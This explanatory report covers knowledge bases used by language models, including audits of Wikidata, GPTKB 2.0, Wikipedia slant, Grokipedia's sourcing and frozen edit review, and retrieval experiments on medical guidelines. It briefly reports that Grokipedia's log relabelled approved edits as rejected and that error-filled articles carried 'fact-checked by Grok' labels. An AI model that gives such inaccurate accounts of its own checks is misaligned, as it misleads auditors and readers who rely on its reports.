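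Google's Knowledge Vault, which Xin Luna Dong and colleagues described in 2014, attached a probability to each fact. Several programs extracted candidate facts from text, tables and the structure of web pages. Another component estimated how plausible each candidate was, given what Freebase already contained. The system combined these signals into calibrated probabilities, so that about 90% of the facts with a probability of 0.9 should be true. A language model with access to these probabilities could be used to show users how doubtful a fact was. Wikidata has ranks and references for its facts but no equivalent probabilities.

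Freebase also served as the answer key for this calibration. If it listed a birthplace for someone, any other birthplace counted as false, and candidates were left out of the test when it listed none. This partial closed-world assumption fails where Freebase's list is incomplete. The test also did not directly check facts for which Freebase listed no answer, though these would have made Knowledge Vault most useful. Google never released Knowledge Vault to the public.

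| Project | How facts got in | Size, gaps and checks on accuracy | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Specialists wrote rules and checked each one | About 30 million assertions; no published accuracy figure | Commercial and closed |
| DBpedia | Programs copied Wikipedia's infoboxes | Experts and crowd workers checked samples | Still published |
| YAGO | Programs read Wikipedia's infoboxes and categories | Judges compared samples with Wikipedia | Still published, mostly from Wikidata |
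| Freebase | Public edits and bulk imports | Birthplace missing for 71% of people | Closed and partly moved to Wikidata |
| NELL | A program read the web and learned from its own findings | Precision on samples fell over time | Remained a research project |
| Knowledge Vault | Programs extracted facts and scored them | A probability for each fact, calibrated against Freebase | Never released |
| Wikidata | Volunteers and bots add statements | 1.7 billion statements, 72% with a reference | Still growing |

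### What audits of Wikidata found

Wikidata opened in 2012. It had about 4 million entries in early 2013, over 80 million in 2020 and about 119 million in October 2025. The figure of 20 billion statements sometimes given for Wikidata is far higher than the 1.7 billion in the table because exports split each statement, with its qualifiers and references, into many smaller ones. Around 24,000 volunteers edit Wikidata each month, about one for every 5,000 entries, and bots make many of the edits. For most statements, then, "curated" means that editors can correct them under agreed rules, not that a person has checked them.

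*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study that compared Wikidata with DBpedia, Freebase, OpenCyc and YAGO on 34 criteria. The five were similar overall, but Wikidata did better on timeliness, trustworthiness and the completeness of its scheme of types and relations. The trustworthiness score only recorded whether references existed, so a false statement with an irrelevant reference would have scored as well as a true statement with a good one.

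Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, looked for signs of error in the database itself. They compared 311 weekly copies from October 2014 to January 2021 and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and never restored. Wikidata held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, about 15 times as many. Another 10 million statements, just under 1% of that total, were still in the database but marked as deprecated.

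These numbers don't translate into an error rate. Editors removed some statements for trivial reasons, such as a missing full stop in "Pamela C. Rasmussen", and Shenoy and colleagues filtered out replacements that were nearly identical to the original. More seriously, a count of removals includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a neglected part of the database will have few corrections even if it contains many errors.

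Their third sign was the violation of Wikidata's own rules. For example, the entry for anything with an occupation should say that it is a person, a fictional character, an animal or one of a few other types. But a true statement can break this rule, as a real baker's occupation does if her entry doesn't say that she is a person. Some errors also break no rule about types, such as a birth year that is wrong but in the right century. Using the three signs together, Shenoy and colleagues found duplicate entries, missing statements and confusion between individual things and classes of things.

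Shen and colleagues searched the November 2025 copy of Wikidata for facts that contradict each other, such as two values for something that can have only one. Their software flagged 2.69% of facts, and human checkers upheld about 74% of the flags in a sample, so about 2% of facts seem to be in real conflict. Wikidata permits such conflicts when sources disagree. At least one of the conflicting values must be wrong, and a model that retrieves only one of them gets no indication of the dispute.

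Amaral and colleagues asked crowd workers, in several languages, whether Wikidata's references supported its statements, how easy it was to find the information in them, and what kind of organisation had published them. They then trained programs on these judgements to extend the analysis to the rest of Wikidata. They found the references very relevant, authoritative, and fairly to very easy to access, though quality varied between languages and with how editors had recorded the source.

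This is good news about groundedness, with some limits. The study covered only statements that have references, and more than a quarter of Wikidata's statements still have none. It counted a source as reliable if it was unlikely to mislead on purpose, so a respectable source that made an honest mistake would pass. Only 60% of the references linked directly to an outside page. The rest pointed to another Wikidata entry, to an identifier in a catalogue, or to a Wikimedia page from which someone had imported the value. An import from Wikipedia shows where the value came from but gives little independent reason to believe it.

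Estimating Wikidata's accuracy would require checking a random sample of all its statements against the facts, which neither Shenoy's team nor Amaral's did. Their audits suggest that editors make many corrections and that most existing references support their statements. But they don't justify assuming that any particular entry is right, and an average would hide the slant, gaps and vandalism that affect some topics more than others.

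### Opening Wikidata to AI systems

On October 1, 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened the Wikidata Embedding Project, a free vector database that lets programs search Wikidata by meaning. Work had begun in September 2024 with Jina AI, which supplies the model that turns entries into vectors, and DataStax, an IBM company that supplies the database that stores them. The service combines vector search with keyword search and reranks the results. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use outside tools. At launch it accepted queries in English, French and Arabic.

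Wikimedia Deutschland wants the project to make AI answers more reliable, more current and easier to trace to a source, and to bring in topics and perspectives that other data neglects. It also hopes to support alternatives to the large technology companies, and suggests that developers could build tools for fact-checking or detecting vandalism.

Tracing answers is the most realistic of these aims, since a developer can show which entry the model retrieved. Wikidata changes as soon as someone edits it, but a vector search will find the old version until someone recomputes the vector, so the promise that the data are "always up to date" holds only for Wikidata itself. Showing that answers are more reliable would require testing the answers themselves.

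The figures published since then concern speed. IBM's *Making open knowledge Gen-AI-ready*, a customer story from August 2026, reports queries 30 times faster and a 90% cut in the time needed to build the system, and says the team is still working on more languages and larger datasets. Faster search makes it more practical for a model to consult Wikidata often, which could help indirectly, but it doesn't make the retrieved statements more accurate or the model more likely to report them faithfully.

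### Bases written by models

Language models now write knowledge bases. One example is xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Another is GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge graph that Hu and colleagues released in August 2026. It contains 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities, all drawn from the memory of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The software started by prompting GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It picked out the people, places and other entities in the answers, then prompted for facts about each of those. A smaller model checked whether each new name referred to something already in the base. The process took 70 days and cost $6,992, or about one dollar for every 5,500 statements. Cyc cost nearly seven dollars per assertion, but its rules are far more general, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

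GPTKB 2.0 is only lightly curated. The software checks whether two names refer to the same thing, but not whether a statement is true. Its instructions tell the model to return nothing for a subject it doesn't know, which lets it abstain in some cases. They also suggest 25 to 50 or more facts for very popular subjects, which may encourage guessing.

To measure accuracy, one of the researchers compared 200 random statements with web sources and judged 94.5% true, 2% false, and the rest plausible or implausible but not settled. A second researcher checked 100 of the same statements and judged 90% true. A language model with web search checked 1,000 statements and classified 92.8% as true.

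If the 200 statements were a random sample and were judged correctly, probably between 90% and 97% of all the statements in GPTKB 2.0 are true (a 95% confidence interval). That makes it far more accurate than a random collection of plausible claims. But it would still contain between 1.2 and 3.7 million statements that the same judge would not have called true, and the sample can't identify them.

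The interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the judges, and the result depends heavily on what the judges see. In the main test, they saw each statement with a short description of its subject, which GPT-5.1 had also written. Three model judges rated only 76% to 84% of statements true on what Hu and colleagues call the "bare task", which apparently leaves out the description. In a separate test before the main run, people who saw no descriptions judged 83.5% of GPT-5.1's statements true. A description can help a judge work out which John Martin a statement is about, but it can also bias the judge towards the model's version of events. If a retrieval system passes on the statement alone, the lower figures may be closer to what its users get.

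Precision also doesn't measure how many facts a knowledge base contains. In the test before the main run, GPT-5-nano had a precision of 86.5%, slightly higher than the much larger GPT-5.1, but it typically gave 8 facts about an entity, while GPT-5.1 gave 47. At those rates, GPT-5.1 would produce about 39 true statements per entity and 8 others, while GPT-5-nano would produce about 7 true statements and 1 other. Hu and colleagues reasonably chose GPT-5.1 for its broader coverage.

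High average accuracy does not make a list reliable. If each statement has a 94.5% chance of being true and errors are independent, a list of 20 statements has only a 32% chance of being entirely correct. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21, partly because of confusion between countries and their governments. A user who asks for the number of members will get a wrong answer even though most of the statements are right.

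The average accuracy may also differ from the accuracy on the questions people ask. Over a third of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata. Most of these are obscure, and they are where a second knowledge base could add the most. Hu and colleagues could confirm that 90.5% of them exist, compared with 96% of entities overall. One they could not confirm was "God and Fatherland", supposedly the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

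Even if its precision were measured perfectly, GPTKB 2.0 would not be an independent source. Its statements have no references and have not been updated since GPT-5.1 was trained. If GPT-5.1 retrieves one of them, it mostly gets its own earlier answer back, and may treat it as confirmation. That could raise the model's confidence without making it more accurate. Hu and colleagues describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of what the model believes, which suggests that researchers could better use it to compare what a model tells users with what it stated when it had no reason to mislead anyone, much as the MASK benchmark does on a smaller scale.

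## Audits of slant, gaps and outdated entries

A knowledge base can mislead even if every entry is true, because people choose which facts to record, how to word them and when to update them. To measure slant or gaps, researchers must compare it with a source they consider neutral or complete, and much of the dispute over their results is about the choice of source.

### Political slant in Wikipedia

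Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu published the best-known measurement of Wikipedia's political slant in 2012. They scored about 28,000 articles on US politics by whether their wording resembled that of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. In Wikipedia's early years the articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the following decade. It shrank mostly because newer articles leaned the other way, while editors' revisions tended to leave the slant of older articles in place.

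A balanced average across articles does little to help a model's users, because someone who asks about one tax or one senator gets the slant of whichever article the system retrieves.

In 2018, Greenstein and Zhu compared nearly 4,000 Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopædia Britannica*'s articles on the same subjects. The Wikipedia articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but they were also longer, and bias per word hardly differed. The gap was smaller for articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised more often.

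Both studies treat an article as neutral if it favours neither party's vocabulary. This is easy to measure, but the midpoint between two parties is not always the most accurate description. Republicans in Congress have often said "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax", which is also the legal name. An article that uses the legal name could therefore count as leaning Democratic. The midpoint also changes when the parties' vocabulary changes, and it means little outside the United States.

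David Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, looked instead at how positively Wikipedia writes about public figures. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, summarise its result as a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment. Calling this bias assumes that the two groups deserve equally warm descriptions on average. That is a reasonable default for large groups of politicians, but a difference in tone could also reflect a difference in conduct.

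Some critics think the slant comes from Wikipedia's rules about sources. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes the objections of Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its chief critics. Sanger argues that editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times* because of partisan bias. He wants Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists and allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints. DiResta replies that the rules are public and that anyone can join the debate about them. That is a good defence of the procedure, but a fair procedure can still produce slanted results if most of the people who take part share the same views.

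### Gaps by gender, country and language

About 15% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women in 2014. After a decade of organised effort by volunteers, the share is about 20%. That is still far below women's share of the population, but an encyclopedia that relies on published sources reflects the choices of the people who wrote them, and for most of history they wrote mainly about men.

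In 2015, Claudia Wagner and colleagues checked several language editions of Wikipedia against outside lists of notable people and found that Wikipedia covered the women on those lists well. But it portrayed women and men differently, for example in how often it mentioned family and relationships. Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue had compared Wikipedia with *Britannica* in 2011. They found that Wikipedia had more articles about women, but that the people covered only by *Britannica* were disproportionately women.

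These results are compatible, since Wikipedia can be no worse than other reference works and still reproduce their omissions. Francesca Tripodi's 2021 study found that editors were more likely to nominate women's biographies for deletion even when the women met Wikipedia's criteria for inclusion, which is harder to explain by a lack of sources.

In 2021, Zaina Shaik, Filip Ilievski and Fred Morstatter compared the race and citizenship recorded in Wikidata for people, including scientists and engineers, with real-world statistics. White people and citizens of European and North American countries were overrepresented, and most other groups were underrepresented. Citizenship is much easier to establish than race. The result for race needs some caution because Wikidata's editors record an ethnic group for only a small share of people and may do so more often for some groups than for others.

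Wikipedia's coverage has similar gaps across places and languages. In 2009 the geographer Mark Graham counted more Wikipedia articles about Antarctica than about any of Africa's 53 countries except one. Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle compared 25 language editions in 2010 and found that 74% of concepts had an article in only one edition. Wikipedia has grown a lot since then, so these numbers are out of date. But a model that searches only the English edition still misses whatever editors have written only in other languages.

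Gaps can make a model less accurate about some groups than others, even if the entries about each group are equally accurate. Suppose a knowledge base covers 90% of the questions people ask about one country and 40% of those about another. With the other values from the earlier formula, the model answers 77% of questions about the first country correctly and 12% wrongly. For the second, it answers 41% correctly and 21% wrongly. An audit that checked only the accuracy of existing entries would find no difference between the two countries.

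### How long entries stay out of date

The time since an entry's last edit is a poor measure of whether it is outdated. A birthplace never needs updating, while a list of cabinet ministers can be wrong within a day. To identify outdated entries, researchers need a dated event that should have led to a change.

A Wikipedia entry can become outdated when a journal retracts, or withdraws, a paper it cites. In a 2025 study, Haohan Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations to retracted papers on English Wikipedia. They classed about 72% as problematic, including those that editors had added after the retraction without mentioning it. The problematic citations stayed in place for a median of about 3.7 years, though editors corrected articles sooner if they attracted more human attention. A claim can be true even if a paper cited for it was retracted, so the median measures how long the support was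 out of date rather than how long Wikipedia was wrong. Few readers notice retractions, whereas editors usually record a more visible change, such as a famous person's death, within hours.

Medical guidelines usually change only when a committee issues a new edition. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines from a US government agency, using expert opinion and searches for newer research. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid and one was unclear. They estimated that half of such guidelines would be out of date after 5.8 years. In 2014 Laura Martínez García and colleagues found that about one in five individual recommendations was out of date after three years.

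If a knowledge base contained only three-year-old recommendations of that kind, at most 80% of its entries would reflect current evidence. In the earlier formula, lowering the share of true entries from 95% to 80% raises the share of wrong answers from 15% to 24%. The outdated answers could all still cite a respected guideline accurately, so readers would need to see the guideline's year, just as they would need the year for Rome's population.

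### Grokipedia and its sources

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. It went online on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. Musk presented it as a remedy for what he considers left-wing propaganda on Wikipedia. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, argues that it is conceptually more a return to an older model, in which knowledge is controlled from the top, than a successor to Wikipedia.

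Much of Grokipedia's initial text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of its articles within three days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia, and they differed little from the Wikipedia versions. Grok had rewritten the others more heavily, especially those on politics, history and people. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93% lacked the notice.

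The two encyclopedias also cited different sources:

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally reliable" on Wikipedia's own list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable" on that list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| "Blacklisted" on that list | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Rated 0.6 or higher out of 1 by outside experts | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use Wikipedia's rules as the baseline. Its editors discourage each other from citing sources that those rules rate poorly, so Wikipedia was almost bound to do better. The last row combines ratings of news sites by several outside groups. Wikipedia also does better there, but the relative difference is smaller, 22% compared with 39% for "generally reliable" sources. Someone who shares Sanger's view could object that the outside raters have the same biases as Wikipedia's editors. That objection is weaker for the most extreme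 sources. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

Neither list rates most of the citations. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikipedia's paid data service, though he did the study independently. The data are public, so others can check the counts.

Some of Grokipedia's citations are circular. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared on X. In the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, the source for a sentence in the introduction was a conversation in which a user had asked for "dirt" on him and the chatbot had described its answer as partly speculative. A reader who sees a numbered citation has no reason to expect this, and a model that retrieves the article would probably treat the sentence as independent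 evidence.

Later comparisons partly disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) found the opposite in the latest version of *Epistemic Substitution*, which covers 1,000 heavily revised articles that they collected in September 2026. The academic share of citations was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated material was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's text had changed in the meantime, but the difference in method probably matters too. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work individually, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if its link led to Google Books or it had no link. This method seems better, although they stress that a source's type does not measure its quality.

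### Does Grokipedia correct Wikipedia's slant?

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia. They scored each article's politics from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by averaging the scores of the news outlets it linked to. Grokipedia articles that closely followed Wikipedia had nearly the same score as the original. Where the text differed more, Grokipedia's sources tended to be further to the right, especially on subjects such as religion and history, but most of the outlets cited were still left-leaning.

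The study later appeared in PNAS, a scientific journal. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that 66% of articles were extensively rewritten. The outlet scores reflect American politics, and an article can cite a left-leaning newspaper for a football result or to criticise the newspaper. The scores therefore measure Grok's choice of sources better than the content of its articles.

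*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) examined the text of articles on contested topics. According to Vlahos and colleagues, the political scoring covered only six pairs and found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with a modest shift to the right in Grokipedia.

Vlahos and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with the articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four language models rated each article on a scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favour". The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

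They used experts' ratings of the politicians' parties to see whom each encyclopedia favoured. On Grokipedia, politicians whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right were rated 0.22 points more favourably on the five-point scale. Wikipedia showed no clear economic tendency. Party support for LGBT equality went with slightly better ratings on Wikipedia (0.08) and slightly worse ones on Grokipedia (−0.10). At least by this measure, Wikipedia has a slant, as its critics say, but Grokipedia's is larger.

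The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition from the prompt for 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The choice of judge mattered far more. Claude rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles and 35% of Wikipedia's as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 84% and 90% as neutral. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is therefore much better established than the amount of bias in either. No people checked the ratings, and the judges may share assumptions from the same training text, including Wikipedia.

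### The case for open editing

Yasseri and Mohammadi defend Wikipedia by arguing that its openness makes bias "visible and contestable". Anyone can see who changed a sentence, and can read and reopen the argument about it on the article's talk page. Readers of Grokipedia can only submit a suggestion, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grokipedia's entry on DiResta contained the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She reported the error, and Grok corrected it about two weeks later.

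Some evidence suggests that a rival encyclopedia also prompts corrections. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies after Grokipedia's launch. Those with a Grokipedia counterpart then got more views and more human edits, and editing increased most where the two versions differed most. This fits the earlier argument that disagreement between sources helps people find errors, although more editing does not necessarily mean the articles improved.

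Openness helps only if people use it. Greenstein and Zhu found that most articles kept their original slant though anyone could edit them, and the retracted papers stayed in public view for years. People who read a language model's answer also tend to lose that visibility, because the model retrieves a sentence without the talk page and usually without the warning that editors placed above the article. Openness also lets organised groups edit in their own interest.

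### The months when Grokipedia stopped

Grokipedia had one public record of its curation, a log of suggested edits and the decisions on them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism studied the log's first few months. The median decision took about three minutes, and by around January 2026 Grok was proposing more edits than people.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that Grokipedia was no longer reviewing suggested edits. Some had waited for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public on June 12. That suggestion also stayed pending, as did similar ones from other users.

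They then collected more than 300,000 pages by entering the 10,000 most common title words into the site's search box, which suggests the most-viewed matches. Of these pages, 34,519 had suggested edits, with 225,496 in total. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24, the day users made them, and had made no decisions since. Decisions had also stopped on large political entries and on the page of a second-division football club. Across the sample, decisions fell to almost zero after April 25, and 13,002 suggestions remained unresolved in early August.

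The articles could have kept changing after the suggestion queue froze, so DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. They found no change in the main text of any page, which is strong evidence that the whole encyclopedia had stopped, not just its suggestion form. Why it stopped is less clear. They reject the idea that spam overwhelmed the system, because 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates and Grok had previously approved about three quarters of such edits. But a tag doesn't establish that a suggestion was sound. And since people submitted an average of only 216 suggestions a week after April, about 3,000 in all, most of the backlog apparently dates from before the freeze. Grok's own proposals had also stopped in stages between March and mid-April, so the system may already have been winding down.

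Grokipedia's current log would also give an auditor a false picture of what Grok had decided. Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on March 14. Each suggestion was tied to a highlighted passage, and where that passage had disappeared, the log changed "approved" to "rejected". For the actress Prunella Scales, the Tow Center's copy lists ten approved edits from the launch week. Nine of these now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. The public feed of edits had already gone offline by early March.

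DiResta and Robertson could observe all this only from outside, and xAI gave no explanation. Volunteers can neglect articles too, but Wikipedia's readers can see when an article was last edited and update it themselves. During the freeze, Grokipedia's users kept submitting corrections that nobody was reading. Thirteen people had written 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 of them.

Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some entries and processing users' suggestions again. Camestros Felapton's blog post *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026) noted that Grokipedia now listed the actor Sam Neill and others who had died since April as dead, and Andy Burnham as prime minister. Felapton still found many errors on less prominent pages. If that is typical, checking only famous entries would make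 the encyclopedia look more current than it is.

### Thirty-two errors and a case for Grokipedia

Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or about one every 175 words (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no errors, but would have four at Grokipedia's rate.

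Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. A separate article attributed Adair's career to a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. Curation is supposed to catch this kind of confusion. Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok", which encourages more confidence than their contents justify.

One biography is a small sample, and Adair chose it because it was about him, but he is unusually well placed to spot mistakes in it. Other reviewers found related problems. PolitiFact checked passages where Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia and found unsupported, misleading or opinionated additions. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger, who shares many of Musk's complaints about Wikipedia, traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok had used uncritically.

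Adair also thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, whose articles include material that Wikipedia lacks. Grok is good at finding details on obscure web pages, and it can add balance where an article needs it. Wikipedia's article about him emphasises trivial events, gives too little space to larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Counting errors would not reveal these faults of coverage. He wants overworked human editors to use AI to find the missing material. That seems sensible if they check each addition, since Grok is evidently much better at finding facts than at rejecting false claims.

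### From the base to the answer

Models consult these sources. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted citations in a large collection of AI answers held by his employer, Ahrefs, which sells data on search traffic. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and Wikipedia about 25 million times. DiResta and Robertson repeat these figures to show that an encyclopedia that is no longer updated could spread outdated information. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but 1,615 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia reaches people through AI systems much more than its search traffic would suggest.

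Law's count doesn't show how many of those answers repeated an error. A model may have cited an accurate sentence in a poor article, listed the page without using it, or detected a conflict with another source. A slanted base also may not make an answer more slanted, since the model may have already learned the same slant from Wikipedia during training. But the effect could be larger than an audit suggests if users mostly ask about the contested or neglected subjects where a base is weakest. Measuring the effect requires changing an entry while keeping the model and the question the same.

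## Experiments comparing answers with and without a curated source

The simplest way to test whether a curated source improves answers is to ask the same model the same questions with and without the source. Comparing two finished systems doesn't show whether the source helped, because the system that has it may also run on a better model.

### Five models and one cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the German guideline for mouth cancer, which 24 medical societies and organisations developed together. The researchers wrote 50 questions, ranging from single facts to descriptions of patients. Seventeen were about the strength of a recommendation or the evidence behind it. Two reviewers took the correct answers from the guideline.

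The retrieval software combined vector search with keyword search, reranked the 20 best candidates and gave the model the top five passages. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the correct one. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the correct one or established knowledge, or made up specifics.

| Model | Hallucination, without → with the guideline | Accuracy, without → with the guideline |
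|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | 3.52 → 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | 3.62 → 4.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | 3.40 → 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 4% | 4.18 → 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | 4.08 → 4.44 |

Across the five models, hallucination fell from 42% to 4% and accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Most of the accuracy gain came from the three weaker models. The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, though a model that starts above 4 has little room to improve.

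Results from a second set of 25 questions on the same guideline suggest that how much a model gains from the source depends less on its general strength than on what it already knows about the questions. DeepSeek started lower on this set, at 3.68, and gained 1.24 points, as much as any of the weaker models. GPT-5 gained 0.64. Hallucination fell from 32% to 1%. In a 20-question pilot on a different guideline, about a jaw disease, it fell from 40% to 4%.

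Some of the remaining errors came from the search. When Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the right section of the guideline, its accuracy rose to 4.96 and it did not hallucinate.

### Why the blinding failed

Three mouth and jaw surgeons also scored the answers, and they weren't supposed to know which ones came from a model with the guideline. In an earlier round, the system with the guideline had cited it in 89% of its answers, which identified the system, so software deleted the citations from every answer in the paired test. Vollmer and colleagues then asked the surgeons to guess which answers had used the guideline, and 98.5% of the 1,498 guesses were right.

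They suspect that some surface clues remained and that experts can recognise a more complete and better-grounded answer. Length may have been another clue, since answers averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it. A surgeon who recognises that an answer used the guideline, and expects it to be good, may score it generously. That would fit the rise in scores for one system that had the guideline, from 3.80 in the earlier round to 4.78 in the later one.

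Vollmer and colleagues responded by treating the surgeons' scores only as supporting evidence. They gave most weight to measures computed from the search logs, then to the automated judge's hallucination flags, and less to the judge's accuracy scores.

The logs show that the search found 92% of the passages it should have found, and that groundedness rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. The 0% was inevitable, because a model without retrieved passages has none to cite. Neither result shows that the answers improved, so the main conclusion still depends on the judge. The judge's scores were close to the surgeons', but the surgeons knew which answers had used the guideline, so the agreement doesn't rule out bias.

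There are better reasons to trust the direction of the result. The judge also read the answers without citations, and the improvement remained after adjusting for length. A mild preference for one style seems unlikely to explain a 90% drop in hallucinations.

The exact hallucination rate is less certain. In the earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, whereas the judge later flagged 36%. The surgeons also flagged 7.3% of answers from the system with the guideline, a higher rate than for three of the four models with no source. Vollmer and colleagues consider the later figures better. But the two definitions of hallucination were similar, so the gap suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on how strictly someone looks for hallucinations.

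### A curated website against Google

A model might benefit just as much from an ordinary web search as from a curated source. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested this with 62 questions in Japanese that patients or their families might ask about cancer. They built chatbots on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long out of date. One version of each searched the public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center, one searched Google, and one had no source. All of them were instructed in the prompt to admit it if they didn't know.

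A clinician classified the answers and consulted a second clinician about doubtful cases. Hallucinations included names of things that don't exist, such as an invented hospital, and unsupported claims that could harm a patient, such as that a particular mushroom works best against cancer.

| Chatbot | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with hallucinations | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, curated site | 22 | 0 | 22 |
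| GPT-4, Google | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| GPT-4, no source | 62 | 23 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5, curated site | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, no source | 62 | 25 | 37 |

The curated site covered 31 questions, half of the total. GPT-4 hallucinated on none of them with the site and on two (6%) with Google, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zero errors in 22 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

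The difference was larger on the 31 questions that the site didn't cover. Both chatbots with the curated site declined all of them. GPT-4 with Google answered 16 and hallucinated on six. That is 19% of the questions but 38% of its answers, about the same as the 35% for GPT-4 with no source. Much of the curated site's advantage therefore came from declining questions, not from answering the rest better.

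GPT-4 mistakenly declined nine questions that the site covered, perhaps because the search failed. GPT-3.5 declined only one of those questions, and although it hallucinated twice, it gave six more good answers than GPT-4.

### How much a wrong answer must cost

Whether 22 safe answers are better than 62 risky ones depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Suppose a good answer is worth one point, a refusal is worth nothing and a hallucination costs L points. GPT-4 with the curated site scores 22. Without a source it scores 39 − 23L. The two are equal when

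L = (39 − 22) / 23 ≈ 0.74

The chatbot without a source answers 40 more questions, giving 17 more good answers and 23 more hallucinations. The chatbot with a source is better if a hallucination does at least three quarters as much harm as a good answer does good. Most people would probably accept that for cancer, where a false answer could lead someone to put off treatment. For GPT-3.5, a hallucination would need to do only 0.39 times as much harm as a good answer does good.

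GPT-4 gave 22 good answers with either source, but with Google it also gave eight hallucinations, so the curated site is better however harmful a hallucination is.

The break-even penalty of 0.74 points per hallucination depends on the mix of questions. On questions the site covered, GPT-4 gave 22 good answers with it and 19 without it, so using the site is better even if hallucinations carry no penalty. On the others, the chatbot without a source gave 20 good answers and 11 hallucinations, so refusing everything is better only if the penalty is more than 1.8 points. The break-even penalty would be 0.14 if the site covered 80% of what people asked, and 1.4 if it covered 20%.

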